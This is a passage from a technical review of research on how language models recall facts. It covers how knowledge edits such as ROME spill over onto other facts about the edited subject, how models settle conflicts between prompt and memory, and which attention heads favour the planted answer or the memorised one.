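The key does not identify the relation. As *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, the relation in "Eiffel Tower is located in" comes after the name, so the name's vectors cannot contain it. The altered value therefore enters the residual stream whenever the model processes the name, whatever the question is. Later layers must ignore New York when the question is about colour, but the search for $v^*$ does little to ensure that they do. Its only safeguard is a penalty for changing how the model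 continues "Eiffel Tower is a".

*Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls the result a "Subject-Dominant Shortcut", because $v^*$ can encode the new answer so directly that the model bypasses the relation. This shortcut is an artificial version of the subject-object shortcut that Elazar and colleagues measured in BERT.

### Too much attention to the subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the damage in GPT-J from 1,683 edits made one at a time. They removed test questions whose answers an edit might reasonably change, such as a person's birthplace after an edit to their citizenship. On the remaining questions about other relations of the edited subject, GPT-J assigned an average probability of 48.4% to the edited answer and 3.3% to the true one.

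The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer (first two rows) or the true answer (other rows). The last column gives results with a remedy described below.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 20.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| The edited fact, reworded | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Same relation, different subject | 82.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Same subject, different relation | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
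| Different subject, after a statement of the edited fact | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |

The edit did little harm when the subject's name was absent. In the last test, the prompt is a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, followed by a question about where the Louvre is. The edited model often places the Louvre in New York too.

To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers compared the last position's attention weights before and after each edit. In each layer, they took the head whose weight on the subject's last token had changed most, then summed these changes across layers. On questions about other relations, this sum correlated with the probability of the edited answer at 0.53. The same calculation for the other tokens gave 0.42. Both correlations are moderate, and a strong edit could raise both attention and the edited answer's probability without one causing the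 other.

The researchers therefore ran the unedited model on the same prompts, saved its attention weights and put them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This cut the edited answer's probability by 54.0% in one of the two problem tasks and 89.6% in the other, and raised the true answer's probability by 28.6% and 739.2%, respectively. Restoring only the attention scores from the last position to the subject's last token had nearly the same effect.

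Another experiment suggests that ROME succeeds partly by making the subject attract attention. The researchers repeated 100 edits on GPT-2 XL but stopped the search for $v^*$ from using changes in attention weights, though the search could still adjust what heads read from the subject. About half the edits worked as well as before, giving the new answer a probability above 95%. For the other half, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Spill-over to other subjects decreased in both groups.

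The remedy in the table, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, adds a penalty to the search for $v^*$. The penalty applies only to heads that give the subject more weight than any head in that layer did before the edit. It more than doubles the score on other relations, to 27.8%, but the unedited model scores 79.7%. The subject's altered vector still carries New York when its attention weight is normal. Wang, Tang and colleagues also suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

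### Editing at the relation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, blame the spill-over on accounts of recall that concentrate on the subject. They ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a component's output at the relation's last token raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. However, the relation's last token was also the last token of these prompts, where one would expect a large effect anyway.

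They also converted the state at this position into its 50 most likely tokens after each layer. The share of tokens that fitted the relation rose until about layer 36 of 48. Their editing method, RETS, changes an MLP at that depth and takes its key from the last position, which has access to both the relation and the subject. Because prompts about different subjects can produce similar keys there, RETS includes a constraint that discourages changes to the MLP's output for other subjects.

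They tested it on 10,000 facts from CounterFact, plus questions about each subject's other relations. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer when the prompt was reworded, and how often it preferred the original answer when asked about another relation.

| Method | Edited fact, reworded | Same relation, different subject | Same subject, different relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
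| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |

In one example, ROME changed a model's output for Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, and the model then gave Shanghai Shenhua as his football club. After the same edit with RETS, the model still gave FC Barcelona.

Without the constraint, RETS produces something close to the relation shortcut. If an edit makes the model output Chinese as Messi's native language, the model tends to give the same answer for other people. Similarities between the keys help explain this. Prompts with the same relation but different subjects had an average key similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction, while the figure for reworded prompts about the same fact was only 0.39. An edit tied to such a key easily spreads to other people, yet can miss the right person when the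 wording changes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues call the subject-centred accounts "seriously flawed", but their results don't contradict the standard account, in which the relation determines what heads extract from the subject. An edit can also work outside the place where the model normally retrieves the fact. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, note that where causal tracing locates a fact poorly predicts where an edit will work.

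Other researchers have tried to limit the spill-over by separating the edited fact from the subject's other attributes. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports improvements of up to 8.3% in preserving those attributes.

### The original fact survives

An edited model usually still contains the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, showed this by setting some of the edited MLP weights to zero. They trained a single mask, which zeroes the same positions for every edit, on 3,000 ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others. Before masking, the original answer was more likely than the new one in less than 2% of cases. In three models, masks covering 10% to 15% of the edited matrix raised this to 83% to 90% for the training edits and 68% to 82% for the others. Results for MEMIT were similar.

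Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits work by "hijacking attention" and suppressing the original fact. Using a form of direct logit attribution, they found that ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer from 0.13 to 4.55 in GPT-2 XL. Later attention layers also contributed much more than usual, and the mask removed this increase. When they kept the mask on during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

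"Overattention" here refers to a contribution to the logit, not an attention weight. This contribution can rise while the weight stays the same, because the edit changes the subject's vector. The mask also weakened the signal at the edited layer itself, so removing the surge does not show that attention suppressed the old fact.

The surge may not be unique to edited weights either. Cao, Wang and Schütze found that attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the extra support for the new answer after ROME, MEMIT and finetuning. They saw a similar pattern when they put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Some of the surge may therefore reflect how models usually produce an answer.

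### Edits that ignore "not"

After a successful edit, the model's answer should also depend on the words around the subject. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine editing methods. They edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or with their negations, then tested each model with both "is" and "is not". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer ("English" in this example) after editing with MEMIT.

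| Question set | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

On the first three sets, "not" made much less difference than it should have. On Wiki-CounterFact, the model seldom gave the edited answer after "is not", so Liu, Xu and colleagues overstate that result when they say that all the methods "collapse entirely" on all four sets.

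They also did not report how unedited models complete the negated prompts. A model that has learned that Darrieux spoke French could sensibly complete "is not" with "English", so the edit may not be responsible for every such answer. The problem is also not unique to editing, since Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning on direct statements could leave a model insensitive to "not". A model that misses the negation may still distinguish a person's mother tongue from their employer, so this failure is narrower than ignoring the relation.

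In a second test, the edited models judged whether the new statement was true. Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact edits made with MEMIT, but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements true. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. An edit can evidently make a model give the new answer without making it treat the new statement as true.

### Imbalance in both directions

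Recall can fail because the subject has too little influence, as in the relation shortcut, or too much, as can happen after an edit. Suppose a model is asked about the Eiffel Tower's colour, and the relation raises the score of "brown" by 5 points relative to "New York". If the subject raises "New York" by 2 points relative to "brown", the model still answers "brown". If an edit increases those 2 points to 9, the model answers "New York". High attention to the subject therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a remedy that simply increases it could replace one error with the other.

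Failure rates in edited models are weak evidence of how often unedited models make this error. ROME keeps adjusting $v^*$ to favour a single answer, which can make the preference for that answer extreme. In GPT-2 XL, Holmov and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.87 for edited facts, compared with 0.045 for the original facts before editing. Ordinary training also pairs many subjects with several relations, so it penalises a model for giving the tower's location when the text is about its colour. Editing a single fact provides almost no such correction.

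The attention swap in GPT-J is more informative about other models because it shows that the attention weight on the subject can help determine the answer even in a 28-layer network. Unedited models also make milder versions of the same error, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

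## How often models follow a prompt that contradicts their memory

A context-memory conflict occurs when a prompt states an answer that contradicts what the model learned in training. The standard test is a prompt like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model has followed the prompt if it gives the planted answer, "London", instead of the memorised one, "Warsaw".

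Suppose a model takes the relation shortcut when it reads, so that it looks for a capital in the prompt without checking which country the capital belongs to. It will find London and copy it, just as a model that reads the statement properly would. The two differ only when the prompt also mentions another country:

| Statement before a question about Poland | Model matching only "capital" | Model matching "Poland" and "capital" | Model ignoring the statement |
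|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's capital is London | London | London | Warsaw |
| Japan's capital is Tokyo | Tokyo | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Both | London or Tokyo | London | Warsaw |

The answer "Warsaw" is evidence against the shortcut, because it depends on the country's name. Evidence for the shortcut would be answers that match neither the model's memory nor the prompt's claim about that country, such as "Paris" or a capital copied from a statement about the wrong country.

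### The original test

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts of this kind. They had GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters reply with a sentence, then checked which city the sentence contained.

Pythia-1.4B gave the planted city 26% of the time and the memorised one 43%, which leaves about 31% of replies with neither. However, the paper reports that 80% or more of replies name one of the two cities, depending on model size. The replies with neither city are the ones that could reveal the shortcut, but the paper does not analyse them.

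The more often a country appeared in Pythia's training text, the more often the model kept to the memorised capital. Larger models also kept to it more often, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. Both results fit the idea that a strongly stored fact can outweigh the prompt.

The planted city's frequency also mattered. Models adopted an obscure capital such as Palikir more readily than a famous one such as Beijing. The opposite would be more likely if the models were answering from the relation, because a capital that is already a common answer should need less support from the prompt.

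### A replication on 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages.

Larger models again tended to give the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation with size was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for sports, authors and founders. But the trend was uneven, and for headquarters it reversed among the Pythia models.

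Missing knowledge explains part of the effect of size. A model that never learned who wrote a book may repeat the planted author simply because it has no alternative. To check for this, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the models for each fact without a planted answer. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the books' authors, so their answers on that relation can't show whether they would follow the prompt over a memorised answer. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so their behaviour on those two relations does reflect a conflict between prompt and memory.

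The effect of a country's frequency held up in 17 of the 31 models by the researchers' criteria. They estimated frequency from general word counts because the training data of most of these models is not public. The table shows how often some of the models gave the memorised capital for the rarest and the most common tenth of countries:

| Model | Rarest countries | Most common countries |
|---|---|---|
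| GPT-2 XL | 5.8% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 18.2% | 80.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, base version | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Ministral-3 14B, instruction-tuned | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may remember even rarely mentioned countries firmly enough that frequency no longer matters. The word counts may also poorly reflect what Qwen3 saw in training.

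Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, had no consistent effect. On capitals, it raised the rate of memorised answers by 41 percentage points on average in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models, but lowered it by 14 points in the reasoning versions and by 10 points in Qwen3. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the researchers gave every model plain text instead of its usual chat format and allowed only ten tokens for the reply, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

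### The same conflict in other words

Wording mattered more than any of these factors. In one experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the planted statement and changed only the wording of the request for the capital. With the question-and-answer form, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases. The rate rose to 71.0% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" and to 95.0% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the full results include this 95-point swing. Swings were much smaller in GPT-2 models, at 7 to 16 points.

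The 0.0% can't be due to missing knowledge, since the same model produced the right capitals after "Of course". The relation shortcut doesn't explain the difference either, because the country, the relation and the planted city were the same in every version, so a model matching only "capital" had the same city to copy each time. The form of the request seems to influence whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. Jang and colleagues similarly found that a model could recall newly learned facts after one form of request but not another.

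Repeating the planted statement also had a large effect. When it appeared twice, every Pythia model preferred the planted capital in 85% to 97% of cases. Replacing the single sentence with a fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models follow the prompt more often, typically by 19 points.

A single percentage for how often a model "ignores its prompt" means little when results vary this much. Depending on which one of these wordings a test used, Qwen3-14B could appear to follow the prompt always or hardly ever.

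### Filler between the statement and the question

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted text between the planted statement and the question. One kind of filler was a passage about plant cells. Another was a series of true statements about other countries' capitals, which left out both the country in question and the one whose capital they had planted. The table shows how often each Pythia model preferred the planted capital to the memorised one, with about 128 tokens of filler:

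| Pythia model | No filler | Plant cells | Other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 93% | 70% |
| 410M | 89% | 90% | 49% |
| 1B | 84% | 70% | 52% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 95% | 34% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 93% | 41% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 81% | 36% |
| 12B | 51% | 62% | 31% |

The plant-cell passage raised the figure for Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, although it mentions no country or capital. When the passage came before the planted statement instead of after it, the figure was only 41%. Nobody has explained this effect, and the same passage lowered the figure by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B.

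Filler statements about other capitals test the shortcut more directly. A model that matches only the word "capital" would have many cities to copy, so it should choose the planted one less often. Six of the seven models did. But they may have switched either to another capital from the filler, as the shortcut predicts, or to the memorised one, which would mean they were using the country's name.

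The percentages in the table are not a direct test of the shortcut, because they compare the probabilities of only two cities, the planted one and the memorised one. When the researchers let the models write freely, filler made answers other than these two more common, but the paper does not list those answers, which would be the most direct evidence for or against the shortcut.

The two-way comparison does allow an indirect check of whether a model ignores the country named in the prompt. For example, one prompt might ask about Poland with London planted, and another about the United Kingdom with Warsaw planted. If the model ignores the country and planting a city has no effect, it ranks the same city higher both times, so the planted city ranks higher in one of the two prompts. If planting a city raises its ranking, the planted city ranks higher in at least one. The test pairs every country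 with every other country's capital, so a model that ignores the country should rank the planted capital higher in at least about half of all prompts.

With other capitals as filler, the four largest Pythia models preferred the planted city between 31% and 41% of the time. When the planted statement was in the middle of about 512 tokens of other capitals, Pythia-1.4B preferred the planted city only 7.8% of the time. The country's name must have made the memorised capital more likely, at least in many of the prompts, so these models cannot generally be ignoring the country when they answer. They may still have taken the shortcut for some countries, and a third capital may sometimes have been more likely than either candidate.

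Superficial copying is most plausible in Pythia-160M, which is among the smallest models and has the least knowledge to draw on. It preferred the planted city more than half the time in every condition, which is compatible with copying a capital regardless of the country. It also preferred the planted city about as often when the prompt said that Poland's capital "is not" London (97%) as when it said "is" (96%). In Pythia-12B, adding "not" cut the figure from 51% to 9%.

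### A capital that belongs to another country

A cleaner test leaves out the planted statement about Poland and states only the capital of another country before the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Llama See, Llama Do* for 15 relations, with 24 countries in the set about capitals.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the other country's capital rose only from about 0.01% to 0.1%. The right capital's probability also rose, from 83% to 91%. On a held-out part of the set, the right capital always ranked first, and the other country's capital ranked about 37th on average. If the model had been matching only "capital", the city in the prompt should have ranked at or near the top.

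Even the small rise is poor evidence for matching by relation. Niu and colleagues found that almost any word in the prompt becomes more likely as an answer, including a word chosen at random. They call this contextual entrainment. On the questions about capitals, the average logit of the word from the prompt rose as follows:

| Text before the question | Logit without the text | Logit with the text | Rise |
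|---|---|---|---|
| Another country's capital | 7.48 | 11.95 | 4.47 |
| A fact of an unrelated kind | 3.73 | 9.07 | 5.35 |
| One random word | 3.59 | 8.68 | 5.09 |

Another country's capital gained no more than a random word did. It ended up higher mainly because it started out as a more plausible answer.

False statements distracted the model more. Given the statement that Germany's capital is Moscow, the model still ranked the right answer first for Nigeria, but Berlin came second and Moscow fourth. The right answer's logit was only 0.86 above Berlin's, which makes it about 2.4 times as likely. The model can't have copied Berlin from the prompt, because it wasn't there. The statement about Germany seems to have made Germany's real capital a more likely answer, and a model with weaker recall of Nigeria's capital might have given the wrong country's.

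Llama-3.1-8B knew these capitals well, which limits what the experiment can show. The shortcut is more likely for subjects whose facts a model has stored weakly or not at all. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, covered a wider range, with 122 relations and 100 subjects for each, half of them invented. They measured how far a statement $c$ shifts a model's answers to a question $q$ with the score

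$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. The score is 0 if the statement changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move further apart.

A model that matched only the relation would react as strongly to a statement about any other subject as to one about the subject it was asked about. In six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, statements that named the right subject shifted the answers more. For open questions, as opposed to yes-or-no ones, the difference was statistically significant for 95% to 100% of the relations, depending on the model. The difference also tended to grow with model size. The score does not show which answer became more likely, so Du and colleagues can't rule out some copying from statements about other subjects, but the subject clearly affects how these models use a prompt.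 *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies the same ability in prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", where the model has to retrieve the food a given person loves.

Familiarity with the subject mattered here too. For 73 of the 122 relations, statements in the prompt shifted Pythia-6.9B's answers about real subjects significantly less than its answers about invented ones. This matches the effect of country frequency in the tests with planted capitals.

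### Models with and without attention

If attention is responsible for how models handle a conflict, a model without attention should behave differently. Mamba language models carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size state instead of attending to individual tokens. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five Mamba models with Pythia models of similar size trained on the same text.

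Sadi and colleagues first asked the largest pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, 200 difficult factual questions. Both models answered only three correctly, and both answered 182 incorrectly. They conclude that replacing attention did not change recall failure, but scores this close to zero could hide a large difference. On the easier set of 111 facts used for the conflict test, Mamba recalled more than Pythia in every pair.

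For the conflict test, they placed a false statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among 8 or 30 unrelated true ones. The table omits the smallest pair of models, which often failed to read the statement even when it was true. The last column covers only the longer texts and only facts that both models could recall.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without the text, of 111 | Repeated the planted answer | Repeated it for facts both knew |
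|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 97% / 64% | 92% / 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 98% / 81% | 94% / 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 97% / 28% | 97% / 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 98% / 85% | 95% / 75% |

Pythia repeated the planted answer more often than Mamba in every pair, and the gap remained when both models knew the fact. When the text stated a true fact that the model had not known, Mamba-790M gave the right answer in 14 of 14 cases and Mamba-2.8B in 7 of 8, so an inability to read the text doesn't explain the gap for the larger Mamba models. Mamba may still read a statement less reliably when it conflicts with a stored fact, as Sadi and colleagues acknowledge. The two model families also differ in ways other than attention.

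The paper treats repeating the planted answer as an error, but the prompt told the models to answer using only the text, and the question began with "According to the text". "Sydney" was therefore the right answer, and Mamba didn't follow the instructions when it answered "Canberra". The experiment suggests that models with attention are better at using their prompt, or at least more likely to use it.

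The instructions probably also explain why Pythia-2.8B followed the planted statement in 98% of cases here, compared with 29% in Fouilhé and colleagues' basic test. Sadi and colleagues also added two worked examples, and the unrelated statements in those examples may have had a similar effect to the plant-cell passage.

This comparison can't show whether Pythia took the relation shortcut. The unrelated statements were about things like triangles and bees, so the text about Australia named only one capital. A model that looked for any capital would have found Sydney as easily as one that looked for Australia's.

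## What attention reveals when prompt and memory conflict

If a prompt says that Australia's capital is Sydney and the model answers "Canberra", the model may not have attended to the statement, or it may have attended to "Sydney" and still favoured its memorised answer. The output alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers have looked for the attention heads that determine which of the two answers the model gives.

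### Heads that attend to the same word but support opposite answers

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here the planted answer is "Google" and the memorised one is "Apple". They used 10,000 facts from CounterFact for each model, all with one-token answers. The planted answer scored higher than the memorised one in 96% of prompts for GPT-2 and 70% for Pythia.

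They located the two answers by converting the residual stream at each position and layer into logits. In GPT-2's early layers, the logit of "Apple" was highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the logit of "Google" was highest at the word "Google" itself. By the last layers, both answers had high logits at the last position, where "Google" began to lead after the fifth of 12 layers. Fouilhé and colleagues saw a similar delay in all four of their model families: one answer took a decisive lead only in the second half of the network.

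Attention contributed more to this lead than the MLPs did, and much of its contribution came from a few heads. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the planted answer, "Google". Two others, in layers 10 and 11, favoured the memorised answer, "Apple", and provided about 70% of the attention heads' total support for it over the planted one. All six heads attended mostly to the planted answer, but the two that favoured "Apple" lowered the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

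Attending to a word can lower its logit as well as raise it. Suppose two heads each give "Google" an attention weight of 0.5. At full weight, the first would add 4 points to the logit of "Google" and the second would subtract 3. At 0.5, the first adds 2 and the second subtracts 1.5, but an attention plot would show the same weight on "Google" for both heads.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight on the planted answer by 5 in the two GPT-2 heads that favoured the memorised answer. This raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, doing the same to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. More attention to the planted answer made the models less likely to give it, so high attention to a statement in the prompt does not show that the model will follow it.

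The intervention is somewhat artificial because the researchers changed the attention weights after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the total could exceed 1. Multiplying by 5 also raises any weight above 0.2 to more than 1, which a softmax can never produce. The experiment shows what these heads do with the planted answer, but it doesn't show that natural changes in their attention decide which answer the model gives.

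### What two replications changed

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study in 2025. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a flaw in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model recalled correctly without the planted statement, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137. The replication corrected this and still found the same specialised heads in both models.

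The result did not carry over well to Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly favoured the planted answer, while support for the memorised answer was spread across many heads. Disabling that one head, or boosting the two that most favoured the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama's heads are less specialised or whether their method had missed the important ones.

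The replication also varied the prompt given to GPT-2. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the memorised answer, counting only replies with one of the two answers.

| Form of the prompt | Unchanged model | Two heads boosted |
|---|---|---|
| "Review:" and a repeated statement | 2% | 31% |
| "Fact Check:" and a repeated statement | 3% | 32% |
| "Redefine:" and a repeated statement | 5% | 46% |
| "Validate:" and a repeated statement | 6% | 50% |
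| "Redefine:" and a question | 50% | 94% |

Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the start of the statement had about as much effect as boosting the heads, though the comparison is inexact because the question set contained somewhat different facts. The 94% also excludes about a third of the replies, which gave neither answer. Still, much of the planted answer's original success seems to have come from the repeated wording, which makes the model more likely to finish the sentence the same way again.

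Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that the subject contained the memorised answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the two heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 gave the memorised answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For the others, 45% of its replies were neither the memorised answer nor the one given in the prompt. Many of the apparent gains in recall may therefore have come from copying part of the product's name.

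It is also unclear whether GPT-2 encodes the memorised answer at the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the answer's early logit there was high for cars and electronics, whose names often contain the manufacturer, but not for arts and entertainment. In Pythia and Llama, the memorised answer was more visible at the relation's words than at the subject. These words follow the subject, so they may carry information about it.

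Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the two GPT-2 heads suppress only false statements. They replaced the planted answer with the true one, so that the prompt included the statement that Apple developed the iPhone. Boosting the heads tenfold then lowered the share of correct answers to below 70%. The heads seem to suppress copying whether the copied word is right or wrong. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to tenfold had little effect, so the result depends on these particular heads.

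A head's role also varied with the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, two heads favoured the planted answer for some categories and the memorised answer for others. Their average effect over the whole data set was almost zero, so a search for heads with large average effects would have missed them.

### Heads whose role depends on the prompt

Some earlier research divided the important heads into "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which promote the memorised one. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed that the same head can promote either answer. They gave a Gemma model two kinds of prompts about capitals, one that stated the false capital in a sentence and one that supported it with a paragraph.

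Li and colleagues reported the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the planted answer in the single-sentence prompts, by 0.11 to 0.18. Removing two of these heads had the opposite effect in the paragraph prompts, lowering that probability by 0.13 and 0.17. They call all four "context heads", which is confusing because a head whose removal makes the planted answer more likely would seem to support memory.

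Interventions on several heads can also work against each other. In the paragraph prompts, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Removing one head can change what another does because each head's effect depends on what earlier heads have added to the residual stream.

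Li and colleagues explain this with a small two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It learns to recall stored facts and to copy, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the final word and repeating what followed it. The first head adds information about the preceding token to each token. The second head uses that information to find the word to copy, but it also attends to the subject and supplies the stored answer.

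When the two answers conflict, the memorised one wins if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the second-layer head's attention scores for the planted answer and the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it supports the planted and memorised answers when it reads those tokens. If $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 4$, the planted answer gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the subject. The memorised answer wins anyway, because 7.4 is less than 10.9. Disabling the first-layer head stops the second-layer head from finding the word to copy, so it then only recalls stored facts.

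In this small model, copying ignores the subject. After "by Google", the model would repeat "Google" at the next "by", whichever product the sentence was about. Matching by wording alone therefore makes the model use its prompt more, although it may use the wrong part. However, the model represents the subject and relation of a stored fact as a single token, so it can't show what happens when attention favours one over the other.

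To control which answer a real model gives, Li and colleagues selected attention heads by their effect on the answer rather than by where they attended, choosing those that had the desired effect in every kind of prompt. They ran the model once to save those heads' outputs, then ran it again with scaled copies of the outputs added. Averaged over six relations, this raised Gemma's rate of correct memorised answers from 11% to 75% in single-sentence conflicts and from almost zero to 73% in paragraph conflicts.

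### When the supplied text contains the true answer

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, describe a shortcut in which models relied on the retrieved text and drew little from the subject named in the question.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Eavan Boland was born in". For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a short text containing the true answer exactly once. They then used attention knockout to block the last position's attention to chosen tokens. The table shows how much the answer's probability dropped.

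| Prompt and blocked tokens | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No text, subject blocked | 95% | Nearly 60% |
| With text, subject in the question blocked | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| With text, answer in the text blocked | Up to 20% | Up to 25% |

A short follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), attributes the 20% and 25% drops to blocking the subject when the prompt included no text. This contradicts the original paper, which reports much larger drops for that condition. In both papers, blocking the subject had little effect when the prompt included the text.

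The vectors that attention transferred from the subject were also shorter when the text was present, falling from 9.0 to 5.6 in Llama and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2. With the text present, the vectors from the answer in the text were longer than those from the subject, at 7.1 in Llama and 20.9 in Phi-2. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the last position gets its information solely from the text and not from the subject in the question.

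That conclusion is too strong. Blocking "Dublin" removed at most a quarter of the answer's probability, but it should have removed most of it if the models had relied solely on reading "Dublin" from the text. They must also have gotten the answer another way, perhaps through later words or from memory. The text about Eavan Boland also repeats her surname, so the models can still read it there when the name in the question is blocked.

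In this experiment, the text and the models' memory supported the same answer, so the results don't show which one the models would follow if the two conflicted. The prompt also told the models to use the text and not their prior knowledge, so relying on the text was correct. The results do show that models can rely heavily on the prompt even when the subject in the question contributes little. A low attention weight on that subject is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is ignoring the text.

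The texts typically contained only one plausible answer, as in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba. Adding the birthplaces of other poets to them would show whether the models match the subject as well as the relation.

### A statement's authority

How reliable a statement sounds can also affect whether a model follows it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told models either that grass "is definitely purple" or that this was an unverified rumour, then asked what colour grass is. The subject, relation and false answer were the same in both versions. In a set of such prompts, Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident statements 90% of the time but the doubtful ones only 14%.

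To find out how the model represents this difference, they first used prompts whose statements were true, so that the prompt and the model's memory agreed. At each layer, they subtracted the average internal state for low-authority wording from the average for high-authority wording. The result is a direction in the residual stream. They then took pairs of false statements and exchanged only the part of the state that lies along that direction:

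$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

Here $h_L$ is the state at the last position for the low-authority prompt, $s$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ measure how far the two prompts' states extend along it. They also made the exchange in reverse and repeated it at eight layers.

If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the two kinds of prompts, and $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ are the rates after the exchange, the score is

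$$\frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

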